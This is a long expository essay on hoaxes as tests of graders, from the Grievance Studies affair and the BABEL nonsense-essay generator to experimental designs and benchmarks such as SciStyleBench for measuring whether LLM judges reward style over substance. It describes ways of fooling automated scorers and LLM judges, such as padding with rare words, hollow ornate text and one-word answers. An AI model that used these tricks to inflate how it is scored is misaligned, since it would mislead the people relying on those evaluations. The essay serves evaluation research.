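In 2017 the philosopher Peter Boghossian (not the Paul Boghossian who defended Sokal) and the writer James Lindsay placed a nonsensical paper about gender in a pay-to-publish journal. The Non Sequitur's *Poe's law and hoaxes* repeats the obvious objection that a bad article in a bad journal proves little about a field. Boghossian and Lindsay tried again with Helen Pluckrose, who edited the online magazine Areo, and set stricter rules. They would aim mainly at ranked, peer-reviewed journals, never pay to publish, and confess if an editor or referee asked whether a paper was a hoax.

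The three wrote twenty papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, which they called "grievance studies". One claimed to draw conclusions about rape culture from inspecting the genitals of almost 10,000 dogs in parks in Portland, Oregon. Another proposed "fat bodybuilding" as a sport. A third adapted a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, replacing the Nazi movement with intersectional feminism. Journalists began asking questions in the summer of 2018, and the authors stopped early. By then, according to FIRE's *The Grievance Studies Affair*, journals had accepted seven papers and published four of them, seven more were still under consideration, and the authors had abandoned the other six.

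Bohannon sent one version to each journal and counted the answers. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose could rewrite a rejected paper or send it to another journal, so their seven out of twenty is not an acceptance rate in the same sense as his figure. They began with crude hoaxes, which failed. New Discourses, Lindsay's website, lists one from this "early, unsuccessful experimental phase", a paper on whether hoaxes like Sokal's are ethical, which the *Journal of Gender Studies* rejected. These rejections count in the referees' favour, though they got far less attention than the dog-park paper.

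The most thorough criticism is *The Grievance Studies Affair Project*, in which the sociologist Mikael Lagerspetz reconstructed the project as an experiment. He concluded that it was ethically and methodologically flawed and "failed to provide the evidence it sought". Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite their articles, were more likely to reject the papers. Papers that claimed to rest on empirical data were more likely to be accepted.

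That second finding is awkward for the hoaxers, because three of the four published papers reported invented observations or interviews. Referees had to take these on trust, by Boghossian and Nagel's distinction. The claims about the dogs may have been absurd enough that someone should have asked for the field notes, but invented data get past referees in other fields too. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel published dozens of papers based on made-up data before his junior colleagues exposed him in 2011. Crooked Timber's *Hoaxes in general* argues that trust is a substitute for checking, so a system with a lot of trust can be both productive and easy to defraud. The ease of faking work in a field is therefore a poor guide to the field's quality.

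The revisions are a problem too. Lagerspetz points out that the hoaxers learned from referees' reports and followed their advice closely, which blurred the line between a hoax and a serious paper. If a referee asks for a clearer argument and better engagement with the literature, and the author supplies both, the accepted paper may be better than the one submitted, and the tester can no longer be sure it is worthless. McAuley and Stewart did not face this problem because their invented poet was supposed to be dead, so Harris could not ask him for changes.

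The project also had no controls. The hoaxers sent no sincere papers of similar quality to the same journals, and no equally absurd papers with invented data to journals of economics or psychology. They suspected that referees would accept weak work if it reached a fashionable conclusion. They could have tested this directly by sending pairs of papers with the same methods and opposite conclusions, one agreeing with the field's politics and one opposing them. Without such pairs, an acceptance may reflect the politics, the invented data, the polish or ordinary generosity to newcomers.

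*Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018) describes a year spent "working inside the scholarship" and compares the method to ethnography, in which a researcher joins a group to learn its customs. On this account, following the referees' advice was the point, because their comments showed what a newcomer had to write to be accepted. A control group would have had no place in the project, just as it would have none in an ethnography.

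This is a fair answer to the complaint about revisions. The referees' reports are probably the project's most valuable product, and anyone can read them to see what the referees praised. But the hoaxers wanted readers to conclude that these fields were unusually corrupt, and they could not show that without comparing them with other fields.

Some readers doubted that all the papers were worthless. The psychologist Geoff Cole read the one on fat bodybuilding and found himself agreeing with many of the field's arguments. *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time* continues his dispute with the hoaxers after their reply to his first critique. *Taking nonsense seriously* (Hannah, 2024) discusses several cases in which scholars found value in writing that its authors called nonsense, even when the scholars knew it was a hoax. Much like the Malley hoaxers, the Grievance Studies authors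 had some readers who saw value in work they had intended as nonsense.

### Is it wrong to hoax a journal?

Hoaxers deceive editors and referees and use their unpaid time without their consent. After the Grievance Studies authors fooled the philosophy journal *Hypatia*, its interim editor, Ann Garry, complained about the deception and the wasted effort, and was upset that they had shared the referees' anonymous comments. *Why the “Grievance Studies” Hoax Was Not Unethical*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians post, quotes and rejects her complaint, but also calls the hoax not very interesting. Thompson, a communication lecturer, wrote in the Australian magazine *Overland* that he thought the real scandal was the authors' indifference to how little time university researchers have. Portland State University, where Boghossian taught, decided that the editors and referees were human research subjects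 and that he should have sought approval from its ethics board.

Lamey, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, defends hoaxers in *The Hoax as Form*, which the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted in July 2025. He argues that authors have no obligation to submit only what they consider truthful or good, and that hoaxes can serve important functions. Sokal had made a similar point about his own article. He wrote that all its sources were real and all its quotations accurate, and that editors should judge an argument whether or not its author believes it.

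This is convincing for arguments, since philosophers often defend positions they doubt and a referee can evaluate the reasoning just as well. It is less convincing for Bohannon's cells or the Portland dogs, because those papers reported events that never happened. A tester who needs to deceive can at least limit the deception to claims that a reader could find to be wrong from the text alone.

Levy (2022) treats hoax submissions as betrayals in *In Trust We Trust*. He argues that people can gain knowledge only by trusting one another, and that scholars cannot deliberately trust less without risking losing trust altogether. He thinks they should rely on their networks to filter out deception over time. Siebert and Schreven (2019) interviewed biomedical scientists in Britain about science hoaxes for *Protean Uses of Trust*. The scientists had similar concerns, and trust was key to how they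 judged the hoaxes.

The harm depends partly on the target. Diago probably wasted no scholar's time, since there is no sign that one read the paper. Hoaxes on good journals waste more time because the referees read what they receive. But these hoaxes also tend to be more informative, since they can reveal something about the referees' judgement.

### What changes when the grader is a machine?

Most of these objections don't apply when a tester runs fakes through an AI grader in private. The test wastes no referee's time, damages nobody's trust, and requires nobody's consent. Automated reviews are also cheap enough that the tester can submit a genuine paper with every fake for comparison. Invented data raise no ethical problem either, provided that the fake never leaves the tester's computer.

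The objections apply again once a fake enters a live system, because people work there too. At the 2026 AAAI conference, a hoax paper would have taken up human reviewers' time. In the Texas school tests, a fake essay would have at least a one-in-four chance of reaching a human scorer. At a conference where some referees quietly use LLMs, a tester cannot know in advance whether a person or a program will read the submission.

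Publishing a hoax causes further damage. A commenter on Diago's account found that OpenAlex, a public index of research, had already listed the paper on prime numbers and recorded two of its references as citations of real articles. Another article in the same issue, by different authors, carried the hoax's title at the top of every page of its PDF. An invented drug trial would be more harmful than a joke about prime numbers, because it might mislead a doctor.

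A tester can avoid most of this by getting the organisers' permission and withdrawing each fake before anyone acts on it, or by running a copy of the grader, with the same model and instructions, outside the live system. Using a copy is safer, but the tester has to know the instructions, and the result applies to the real grader only if the copy matches it.

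## What must a hoax control for before it measures a grader?

A hoax alone cannot show whether a grader has any judgement, because a grader that rejected every submission unread would pass and one that accepted every submission unread would fail. The tester also needs to send control items, which are genuine work sent to the same grader under the same conditions. The Grievance Studies hoaxers, for example, sent no control items.

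Fakes and control items together give two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of sound work that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of bad work that it rejects. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend judging LLM judges by a combination of the two called Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect grader scores 1. The grader that accepts everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the one that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a coin toss.

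Real LLM judges have come close to accepting everything. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues asked 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to check comments that LLMs had written on 366 faulty school programming exercises. Most of the models approved over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge exactly at those limits has a J of 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but approved only 83.8% of the valid ones, for a J of 0.37. Simple accuracy hides the problem, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid and a program that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, the three best judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer.

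### Four versions of one item

A high J doesn't show what the grader is responding to. If the genuine essays are well written and the fakes are clumsy, a grader that scores only polish will separate them perfectly.

More real-world data does not solve this, because good content and good presentation usually come together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed a French website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for one. Models that used more bold type, lists and headers tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.60). Perhaps voters like formatting, or better models also organise their answers better. The votes cannot show which explanation is right, and the paper concludes that someone has to vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

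The simplest way to do this is to write each item in four versions, which cross strong or hollow substance with plain or ornate style. For an essay on the First World War, one sentence from each might be:

- **Strong, plain:** "Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, which helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a general war."
- **Strong, ornate:** "In a pledge whose echoes would resound across a continent, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, which helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a general war."
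- **Hollow, plain:** "The war had many causes, and some mattered more than others."
- **Hollow, ornate:** "The conflict arose from a complex interplay of forces whose significance still shapes our understanding of the era."

Suppose a tester writes many such sets and sends them all to one grader, which marks out of 10. The mean scores below are invented.

| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6.0 | 7.5 |
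| Hollow | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Ornate style adds 1.5 points to a strong essay and 2.5 to a hollow one, an average of 2.0. Strong substance adds 1.5 points to a plain essay but only 0.5 to an ornate one, an average of 1.0. The grader therefore gives style twice as much weight as substance, and it distinguishes strong essays from hollow ones less well when the style is ornate. It also scores the hollow ornate essay a full point higher than the strong plain one.

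A classic hoax would have produced only the 7.0. That score could equally have come from a grader that ignores style and gives 9.5 to both strong versions and 7.0 to both hollow ones. Such a grader is lenient, but it ranks the essays correctly.

Some LLM judges grade much more generously than others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays, although all twelve had similar, moderate correlations with human marks (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing a model with a newer release shifted the marks by up to 133 points. The same release of the same model should therefore grade all four versions of an item, ideally close together in time.

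### Sending the same thing twice

An LLM judge may grade the same text differently on a second run, so a verdict that changes after a tester adds ornate language might have changed without the addition.

A grader may change its verdict when it gets the same prompt twice, even if nothing has been added. To control for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every original prompt twice to seven LLM judges and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They counted how many verdicts changed when they added an irrelevant cue, such as an invented citation, and subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the original prompt. If a cue changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and repetition changes 9%, the cue's measured effect is 3 percentage points.

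One recent LLM judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of questions when it got the same prompt again, whereas most of the decision models almost never did. Without a correction for such changes, the typical decision model looked more robust than the typical LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests, but with the correction it did in only three.

Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated marks made them steadier but not more accurate, since averaging doesn't remove a judge's consistent harshness.

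Lukassen and colleagues also show why the strong ornate version is necessary. The decision models they tested marked down invented citations whether they were attached to the better or the worse of two answers. When the citations were on the worse answer, the typical model's accuracy at picking the better one rose from 66% to 81%. When they were on the better answer, it fell to 41%. The first result alone would have suggested that the models could detect fake scholarship. A hoax puts fancy presentation only on bad work, so a tester can't tell from it whether a grader is discerning or just dislikes fancy presentation.

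### How many fakes?

If a grader rejects all 60 independent fakes in a test, its true acceptance rate could still be nearly 5%. A grader that accepts 5% of fakes has a 95% chance of rejecting each one, and therefore a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of rejecting all 60. That is just under the usual 5% cut-off, so the test rules out an acceptance rate of 5% or more, but not one slightly lower.

If something has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With 60 trials the limit is 5%, and the tester would need 300 to lower it to 1%. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule also works in the other direction, so a grader that accepts all 60 fakes might have a true acceptance rate as low as 95%.

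The error bars that many researchers use are badly wrong when a grader rejects every fake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when p is 0 or 1. A researcher who applied it to the 60 rejected fakes would report an acceptance rate of 0% with no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which puts the upper limit at about 6%.

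A single acceptance is even weaker evidence. A grader that accepts only 5% of fakes could still accept the first one it gets, so one successful hoax like Ern Malley doesn't rule out a grader that good.

The rule also requires the fakes to be independent. Sixty essays from one template with the names changed are closer to one fake than to sixty, because a grader that catches the first will probably catch the rest. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Bohannon's lichen study sent essentially one paper to 304 journals, so we can learn a good deal from it about the journals but little about how they would treat other kinds of bad paper. A test of an AI grader usually has one grader and many fakes, so variety among the fakes matters more than it did in Bohannon's study.

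### SciStyleBench

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies something close to the four-version design on a large scale. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, tests LLM judges on research ideas. Judging ideas is a practical problem because automated research systems can easily generate thousands of them, and somebody has to decide which ones deserve an experiment.

Ji and colleagues took 600 ideas from papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 15 versions of each:

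- Three are for comparison: the original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetorical packaging.
- Five change only the style, by making the idea wordier, grander, more confident, more insistent on its novelty or more insistent on its usefulness.
- Three change the substance. "Hollow" removes the substantive support but keeps the persuasive presentation, "Flawed" adds weaknesses in the logic, and "Enriched" adds real information.
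- Four are mixtures. "Deceptive Hollow" combines a hollow idea with grand, novelty-stressing language, and is the nearest thing in the set to a classic hoax. The others are a confident flawed version, a wordy enriched one, and one called "Ultimate Hype", which combines three kinds of packaging on an intact idea.

The judges scored novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity in three settings: with no background reading, with titles and abstracts from a fixed collection for the idea's field, and with the 50 most relevant papers found for that idea. Every version of an idea came with the same reading in the same order.

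#### The three measures

Write s(x) for the score that a judge gives to version x. The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how far the score moves when only the style changes:

SBI = average of |[s(styled) − s(plain)] − [s(paraphrase) − s(plain)]|

A lower SBI is better. The two s(plain) terms cancel, so the SBI is the average absolute difference between the styled version's score and the paraphrase's score. It doesn't show whether a judge scores ornate style higher or lower. It also counts random variation as bias, because a judge that gave the same text different marks on two runs would have an SBI above zero. Repeating the prompts, as Lukassen and colleagues did, would have separated random variation from bias.

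The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) uses pairs of versions (a, b) in which a has the stronger substance: enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed.

SRR = number of pairs with s(a) > s(b) ÷ number of pairs

The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) uses pairs (h, l) in which h is a strong idea in plain language and l is a weak idea with persuasive packaging:

AWR = number of pairs with s(h) > s(l) ÷ number of pairs

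Higher is better for both. Ties count as failures, so a judge that gives everything the same score gets 0, not 0.5. In the invented example, the strong plain essay got 6.0 and the hollow ornate one got 7.0, so a pair with those scores would lower the AWR.

#### Results

Across four general-purpose judges and the three settings, the average SBI was 0.566 points, the SRR was 0.504 and the AWR was 0.554. The judges thus gave the better idea a strictly higher score only about half the time. Style affected clarity scores most, by 1.185 points on average, which is partly reasonable because wordy or grand writing can be less clear. Feasibility scores were next, at 0.702 points, which is harder to justify because rewording an experiment's description doesn't make the experiment easier.

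Ji and colleagues then added SciStyleExtractor, a small trained model that processes each idea first and adds a note to the judge's prompt. The note contains the name of the idea's style, an estimate of how far it is from neutral, and an instruction not to reward the style. The judge itself stays the same. With SciStyleExtractor, the averages were 0.501, 0.759 and 0.899.

The averages conceal big differences between judges. The figures below are means over the three settings, without the aid and then with it.

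| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

Without background reading, Llama-3.1-8B scored the strong plain idea above the packaged weak one in only 1% of pairs. Qwen3.5-4B did well even without the reading, and better than the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, perhaps because the larger model gave many versions the same score and ties counted against it. Background reading made both larger judges more sensitive to style, so the small improvement in the average SBI came entirely from the two smaller ones.

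Background reading did not help much. For the four judges without the aid, reading chosen for the particular idea cut the average SBI from 0.73 to 0.32 compared with no reading, but the SRR also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. The judges seem to have given more similar scores to everything. OpenReviewer, a model trained specifically to review papers, was an extreme case. With the fixed collection, its SBI was only 0.078, an excellent result on its own, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. Its scoring was equivalent to that of the grader that accepts everything, so Ji and colleagues are right to insist on reading the three measures together.

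Simply asking the judges to think about style before scoring barely helped, giving 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571. When a strong LLM wrote the notes in place of the trained aid, the AWR rose to 0.853, but the SBI nearly doubled to 0.999, which Ji and colleagues interpret as overcorrection.

The changes in score affect which ideas get chosen. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas and then changed their style, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty changed.

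#### How far to trust it

The title, *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, is stronger than the results. Without the aid, the plain strong idea won 55% of the adversarial pairs outright, so the packaged weak idea won at most 45%. Style clearly won with Llama-3.1-8B, but not with Qwen3.5-4B.

The AWR also has the weakness that Lukassen and colleagues found with citations. Its pairs always put the persuasive packaging on the weak idea, so a judge that marked down all such packaging would get a perfect score. Something like this may have happened when the strong LLM wrote the notes for Qwen3.5-4B. The AWR was 1.000 in all three settings, yet the SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The trained aid's jump in AWR from 0.554 to 0.899 could be partly the same effect. The rise in SRR is better evidence that the aid helps. But the SRR's comparison of plain with hollow has a similar flaw, because the "Hollow" version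 keeps its persuasive presentation. The benchmark lacks the fourth cell of the design, a version that is both hollow and plain.

The versions also may not match their labels. Two human annotators checked a sample of the style-only versions and judged that roughly 93% had kept their scientific substance. For Ultimate Hype, they judged the quality to be the same as the original's in only 82.5% of pairs. They did not check the hollow versions. A language model told to remove the substance from an idea may leave some in, and a judge would then be right to give the idea some credit. If the aid learned from versions that DeepSeek-V3 wrote to the same instructions, it may have learned to spot that model's writing habits, and might do worse on hollow proposals written by people.

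The main table understates the uncertainty in the results for individual judges. It reports standard errors such as 0.0025 for a rate of 0.51. These match p(1 − p)/100, which is the square of the standard error for 100 pairs. The correct figure would be 0.05, so the true rate could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower. The change in Llama-3.1-8B is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences between judges could be due to chance.

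All six judges in the study, including two specialised reviewers, are open models, and four of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest judges of late 2026 would do.

### Has the grader seen the fake before?

A famous hoax is a bad test for a language model, because the model was probably trained on text about it. In November 2025 Normand Peladeau gave several models the first two paragraphs of Sokal's hoax article, presented them as a paper proposed for a philosophy of science conference, and asked whether to accept it. Causal Map (2025), a research-software company, reports in its online notes that leading models such as GPT-5 recognised the text, while some others seemed to be fooled.

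This is contamination, meaning that the grader's training data included the test item or an account of it. If a model recognises Sokal's text and rejects it, the rejection isn't evidence of good judgement, because the model might have accepted the same two paragraphs if they had been new. The trial therefore can't show that the leading models are better judges than the ones that accepted the text, though they may well be.

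Contamination can also raise a score. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked the model DeepSeek R1 to rate 30 short texts, from famous novels to anonymous forum posts, and read the reasoning it wrote before each rating. R1 named the author or the work for six texts, including four of the five literary passages. Those four averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the fifth, by James Baldwin, got 8.

Moëll tried to separate fame from quality by writing new passages in the style of the same five novelists. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations are worse, so the gap may reflect quality, recognition or both. An unpublished passage by one of the novelists, such as Toni Morrison, would be a better control, if one were available.

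The best protection is to write new items and keep them private, because a vendor's model may learn to recognise even obscure test phrases after someone publishes them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners wrote new law questions and model answers before collecting any answers to grade, so no model could have seen them. The law itself was public, but a model should know the law to grade a law exam, and the tester only has to make sure it hasn't seen the answers.

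A tester who has to use old material can check for contamination. Sunkavalli gave each model the first 150 words of an essay and measured how closely its continuation matched the real one, with newly made essays for comparison. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model can recognise a text without being able to recite it.

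The four-version design only partly protects against a model recognising the original. If the model recognises it behind all four versions, its memory may raise all four scores about equally, leaving the differences between them unchanged. But the model might also use what it remembers to fill the gaps in a hollow version. This could have happened in SciStyleBench, because its ideas come from published papers.

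### Does the grader know what the job is?

Causal Map raised a different objection to Peladeau's trial, questioning whether a simple sentence gave the models enough background. A human referee for a philosophy conference knows roughly what the conference is for, how good a proposal has to be and how many the organisers can take. A model that gets two paragraphs and a short question has to guess all this, and it may guess that the conference takes most proposals. The opening of Sokal's article also doesn't include the absurd claims about π and the axiom of choice, which come later. If the model accepts the proposal, it may have misjudged the text or only the conference.

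Human graders can make the same complaint. Ross's claim that the editors of *Social Text* never read Sokal's article as scholarship is plausible partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what they were supposed to judge.

A tester can prevent this argument by stating the task in full, including the criteria, the standard and the consequences of accepting, and by sending the same statement with the control items. If the instructions are too vague or too lenient, the grader will also accept mediocre genuine work, and the tester will see this in the control results. A warning that some submissions may be fake must also go with the control items. It will probably make the grader reject more fakes, but it may also make the grader reject more sound work, and only the control items can show whether it did.

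The exact wording of the marking instructions needs checking as well, because a result that holds under only one wording can't be attributed to the grader alone. Sunkavalli paraphrased the instructions and compared how the models ranked from harshest to most lenient. The order hardly changed for the Portuguese essays but changed considerably for the English ones.

If a school or conference already uses an AI grader with a one-line prompt, a fair test uses the same prompt, because the real marks are produced with it. A tester who wants to know what the model could do with better instructions should run a second test and not report its result as the performance of the system in use.

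## What happened when essay-marking software was given generated nonsense?

People were trying to fool essay-marking software long before LLM judges existed. In 2001 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate school, published a study in which it invited experts to trick its marking program, e-rater. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor write in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) that repeating the same paragraphs worked.

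Defenders of essay-marking software repeatedly told Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, that expert writers could fool it but students could not. *BABEL Generator* describes how he tested this claim by submitting essays from "something less intelligent than any student, another computer".

### The BABEL generator

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language generator, or BABEL, over four weeks, meeting once a week. The user types one to three keywords, and the program builds an essay from random sentences with plausible grammar and long, rare words, much as SCIgen builds computer-science papers. One essay began "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Another included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." These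 essays are an extreme kind of hollow text, since a reader can parse most of the sentences before finding that they mean nothing, though Perelman calls them gibberish.

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that nonsense essays generated by BABEL got high marks from all four marking programs the team could access. A fifth company, Pearson, refused access because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that the program MY Access! gave a BABEL essay 5.4 out of 6 in a demonstration for a journalist.

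The most detailed results are for e-rater, which Perelman reached by paying to use a GRE practice website. It marks essays from 1 to 6. The 38 BABEL essays that received a mark averaged 5.3, and none got less than 4. Comments on the top-scoring ones included "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". Perelman's page lists the length of each essay, and the marks follow it closely:

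| Length in words | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 550 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 550–949 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 950–999 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

BABEL normally writes about 500 words. To make the longer essays, Perelman generated two meaningless essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. These combined essays received most of the top marks.

Perelman sent no genuine essays for comparison. That would usually be a serious flaw, but it matters less here because sixteen of the nonsense essays scored 6, the maximum, which no genuine essay could have beaten. The 38 essays were also far from independent, since they all came from one generator and answered only eight different questions. The results show that e-rater could give top marks to this kind of nonsense, but not how it would have treated other kinds.

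### Why e-rater rewarded it

E-rater calculated a set of numerical features for each essay and added them up with fixed weights:

score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₙfₙ

Some of the features (the f's) counted errors in grammar, usage and mechanics such as spelling. Others measured how rare and how long the words were, how varied the sentences were, and how well the essay was organised and developed. According to Perelman, the software judged organisation and development by the number of paragraphs, or similar units, and their average length. ETS chose the weights (the b's) so that the totals matched human marks on a large collection of student essays as closely as possible.

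This works fairly well on sincere essays, where length and vocabulary tend to go with quality. Perelman compares the features to a house full of books. The owner is probably well read, but an interior decorator can buy books by the foot. BABEL produced long paragraphs, rare words, and phrases that sound like transitions, and the formula did not measure whether the sentences meant anything. It also had no penalty for excess, so words rarer than any student would use raised the score further.

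BABEL made grammatical mistakes, but many of them probably didn't lower its scores. Perelman cites research in which the classroom version of e-rater caught only about 40% of errors with articles and 25% of errors with prepositions.

### The filter

ETS's researchers confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated over 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 real exam questions, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, lowered many marks to 3. But on one task, which asked candidates to compare arguments from two sources, the marks did not change, and Perelman points out that nearly all were 5s.

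Cahill and colleagues then built a filter by training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on e-rater's features for BABEL essays and for sincere essays with similar marks. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays kept out of the training. The rarity of the vocabulary, which had helped BABEL get its high marks, would almost have been enough by itself to identify the BABEL essays, since their values for that feature barely overlapped with those of real students' essays.

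They also checked for false positives, which few hoaxers have done. The filter flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 real exam essays, and human markers had given all but one of these a score of 1 or judged them unscorable. This is a strong test of whether software can recognise BABEL output.

Recognising BABEL's output is much easier than recognising nonsense in general, though. The filter only decides which essays should bypass the scoring formula and doesn't change the formula itself. If a student padded a thin argument with long words, the essay would probably differ enough from BABEL's output to pass the filter, and it would still get whatever extra marks the formula gives for long words. Perelman called the filter a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, since no student could run BABEL in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues agreed that students were unlikely to produce such text, and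 that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to detect.

An earlier ETS study replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80–90% of the marks stayed the same. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. He also cites ETS's finding that e-rater gave GRE essays from mainland China over half a point more than human markers did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be the reason, because students there memorise long passages that are well written but slightly off topic. If so, memorised passages are a more realistic threat than BABEL.

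Cahill and colleagues tried a more general method. They represented each word by a list of numbers, arranged so that words with related meanings have similar lists. They then averaged the similarity of every pair of words in an essay, leaving out very common words such as "the". BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on the five exam tasks, and sincere essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The measure separated the two groups well on four tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the comparison of two sources, the task on which e-rater had kept giving BABEL essays 5s.

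### Human markers as a safeguard

ETS's best defence is that e-rater does not mark the GRE alone. Under the 2020 rules Perelman quotes, at least one trained person marks each essay before e-rater does. If the two marks agree closely, the final score is their average. If they don't, a second person marks the essay and e-rater's mark is dropped. A BABEL essay would presumably get a very low mark from the first person and a 4 or 5 from e-rater, so e-rater's mark would not count. The practice website Perelman used had no human markers, so his results apply to e-rater and not to the exam.

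Comparing e-rater's mark with a person's protects the exam against complete nonsense. It works less well against padding, because e-rater could give a padded essay a mark only slightly higher than the person's, and marks that close are averaged. It also requires people to read every essay, which doesn't happen in the Texas state tests.

### Neural essay scorers in 2020

By 2020 many researchers had moved from hand-chosen features to neural networks, which learn from marked essays what to measure. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested four such networks and EASE, an older program that BABEL had already fooled. The researchers changed up to 25% of the text in real school essays, for example by adding song lyrics, false statements or unrelated lines from Wikipedia. Unrelated additions raised the marks on average.

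They also asked 200 people to mark altered essays. On a ten-point scale, the people took off 3 or 4 points on average, whereas the programs' marks ranged from about 1 point higher to 2 points lower, depending on the alteration. The comparison favours the people, because they were told the original essay's mark and so had a reason to look for what had got worse. Most of each essay was still genuine and deserved some credit, but it is hard to see why adding song lyrics should raise the mark.

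Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, looked for the cause. They used integrated gradients, which divides an essay's score among its words, and then deleted the words that contributed least. One network, SkipFlow, needed only 31% of the words on average to give a mark within one point of the original, and another needed about 51%. The order of the important words also made little difference. Parekh and colleagues called this "word-soup" scoring. Adding a false statement such as "the world is flat" raised the score, so the score apparently depended on the words and not on whether the claim was true.

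They also found that rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the marks, the opposite of what critics of e-rater would expect. These networks might therefore have marked BABEL's essays down for their vocabulary, but they might equally have marked down a good essay that used "legerdemain" correctly. Perelman's team had based BABEL on ETS's published description of e-rater, and a fake that exploits one grader's weaknesses may fail with another grader that is no better at judging meaning.

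Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, tried a broader safeguard than ETS's. Their scorer learns what normal answers to a question look like inside the network and gives zero to any essay too far from them. It needs no examples of bad essays in training, so it isn't tied to one generator. However, it could also reject a good but unusual answer.

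### Current language models

A language model has learned far more about how words go together than e-rater's formula could express, so it ought to detect that BABEL's text is odd. In an informal test in May 2026, the education blogger Peter Greene gave the free version of ChatGPT some old BABEL text and asked it to rewrite and evaluate the text (*ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, 2026). ChatGPT repaired the sentences. For example, it changed "expedited" to "eradicated" in a claim that warfare will never be "expedited". It credited one paragraph with "strong philosophical ambition" but also called the meaning unclear, and it described a later passage as "semantically unstable".

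Greene considers this a failure, because the text had no ambition and no meaning to be unclear about. That seems a little harsh, since ChatGPT noticed that the words didn't fit together, which e-rater did not. The trial is anecdotal. Greene used a few passages and one model, asked for no mark, and included no genuine student writing, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT would have failed the essay or given it a good mark for ambition.

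*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marked short answers against a reference answer. The model rejected over 90% of answers that had no content, such as "I don't know", or were written to manipulate it. But when the whole answer was the word "solution", it sometimes generated a correct justification from the reference answer and gave the student credit for it.

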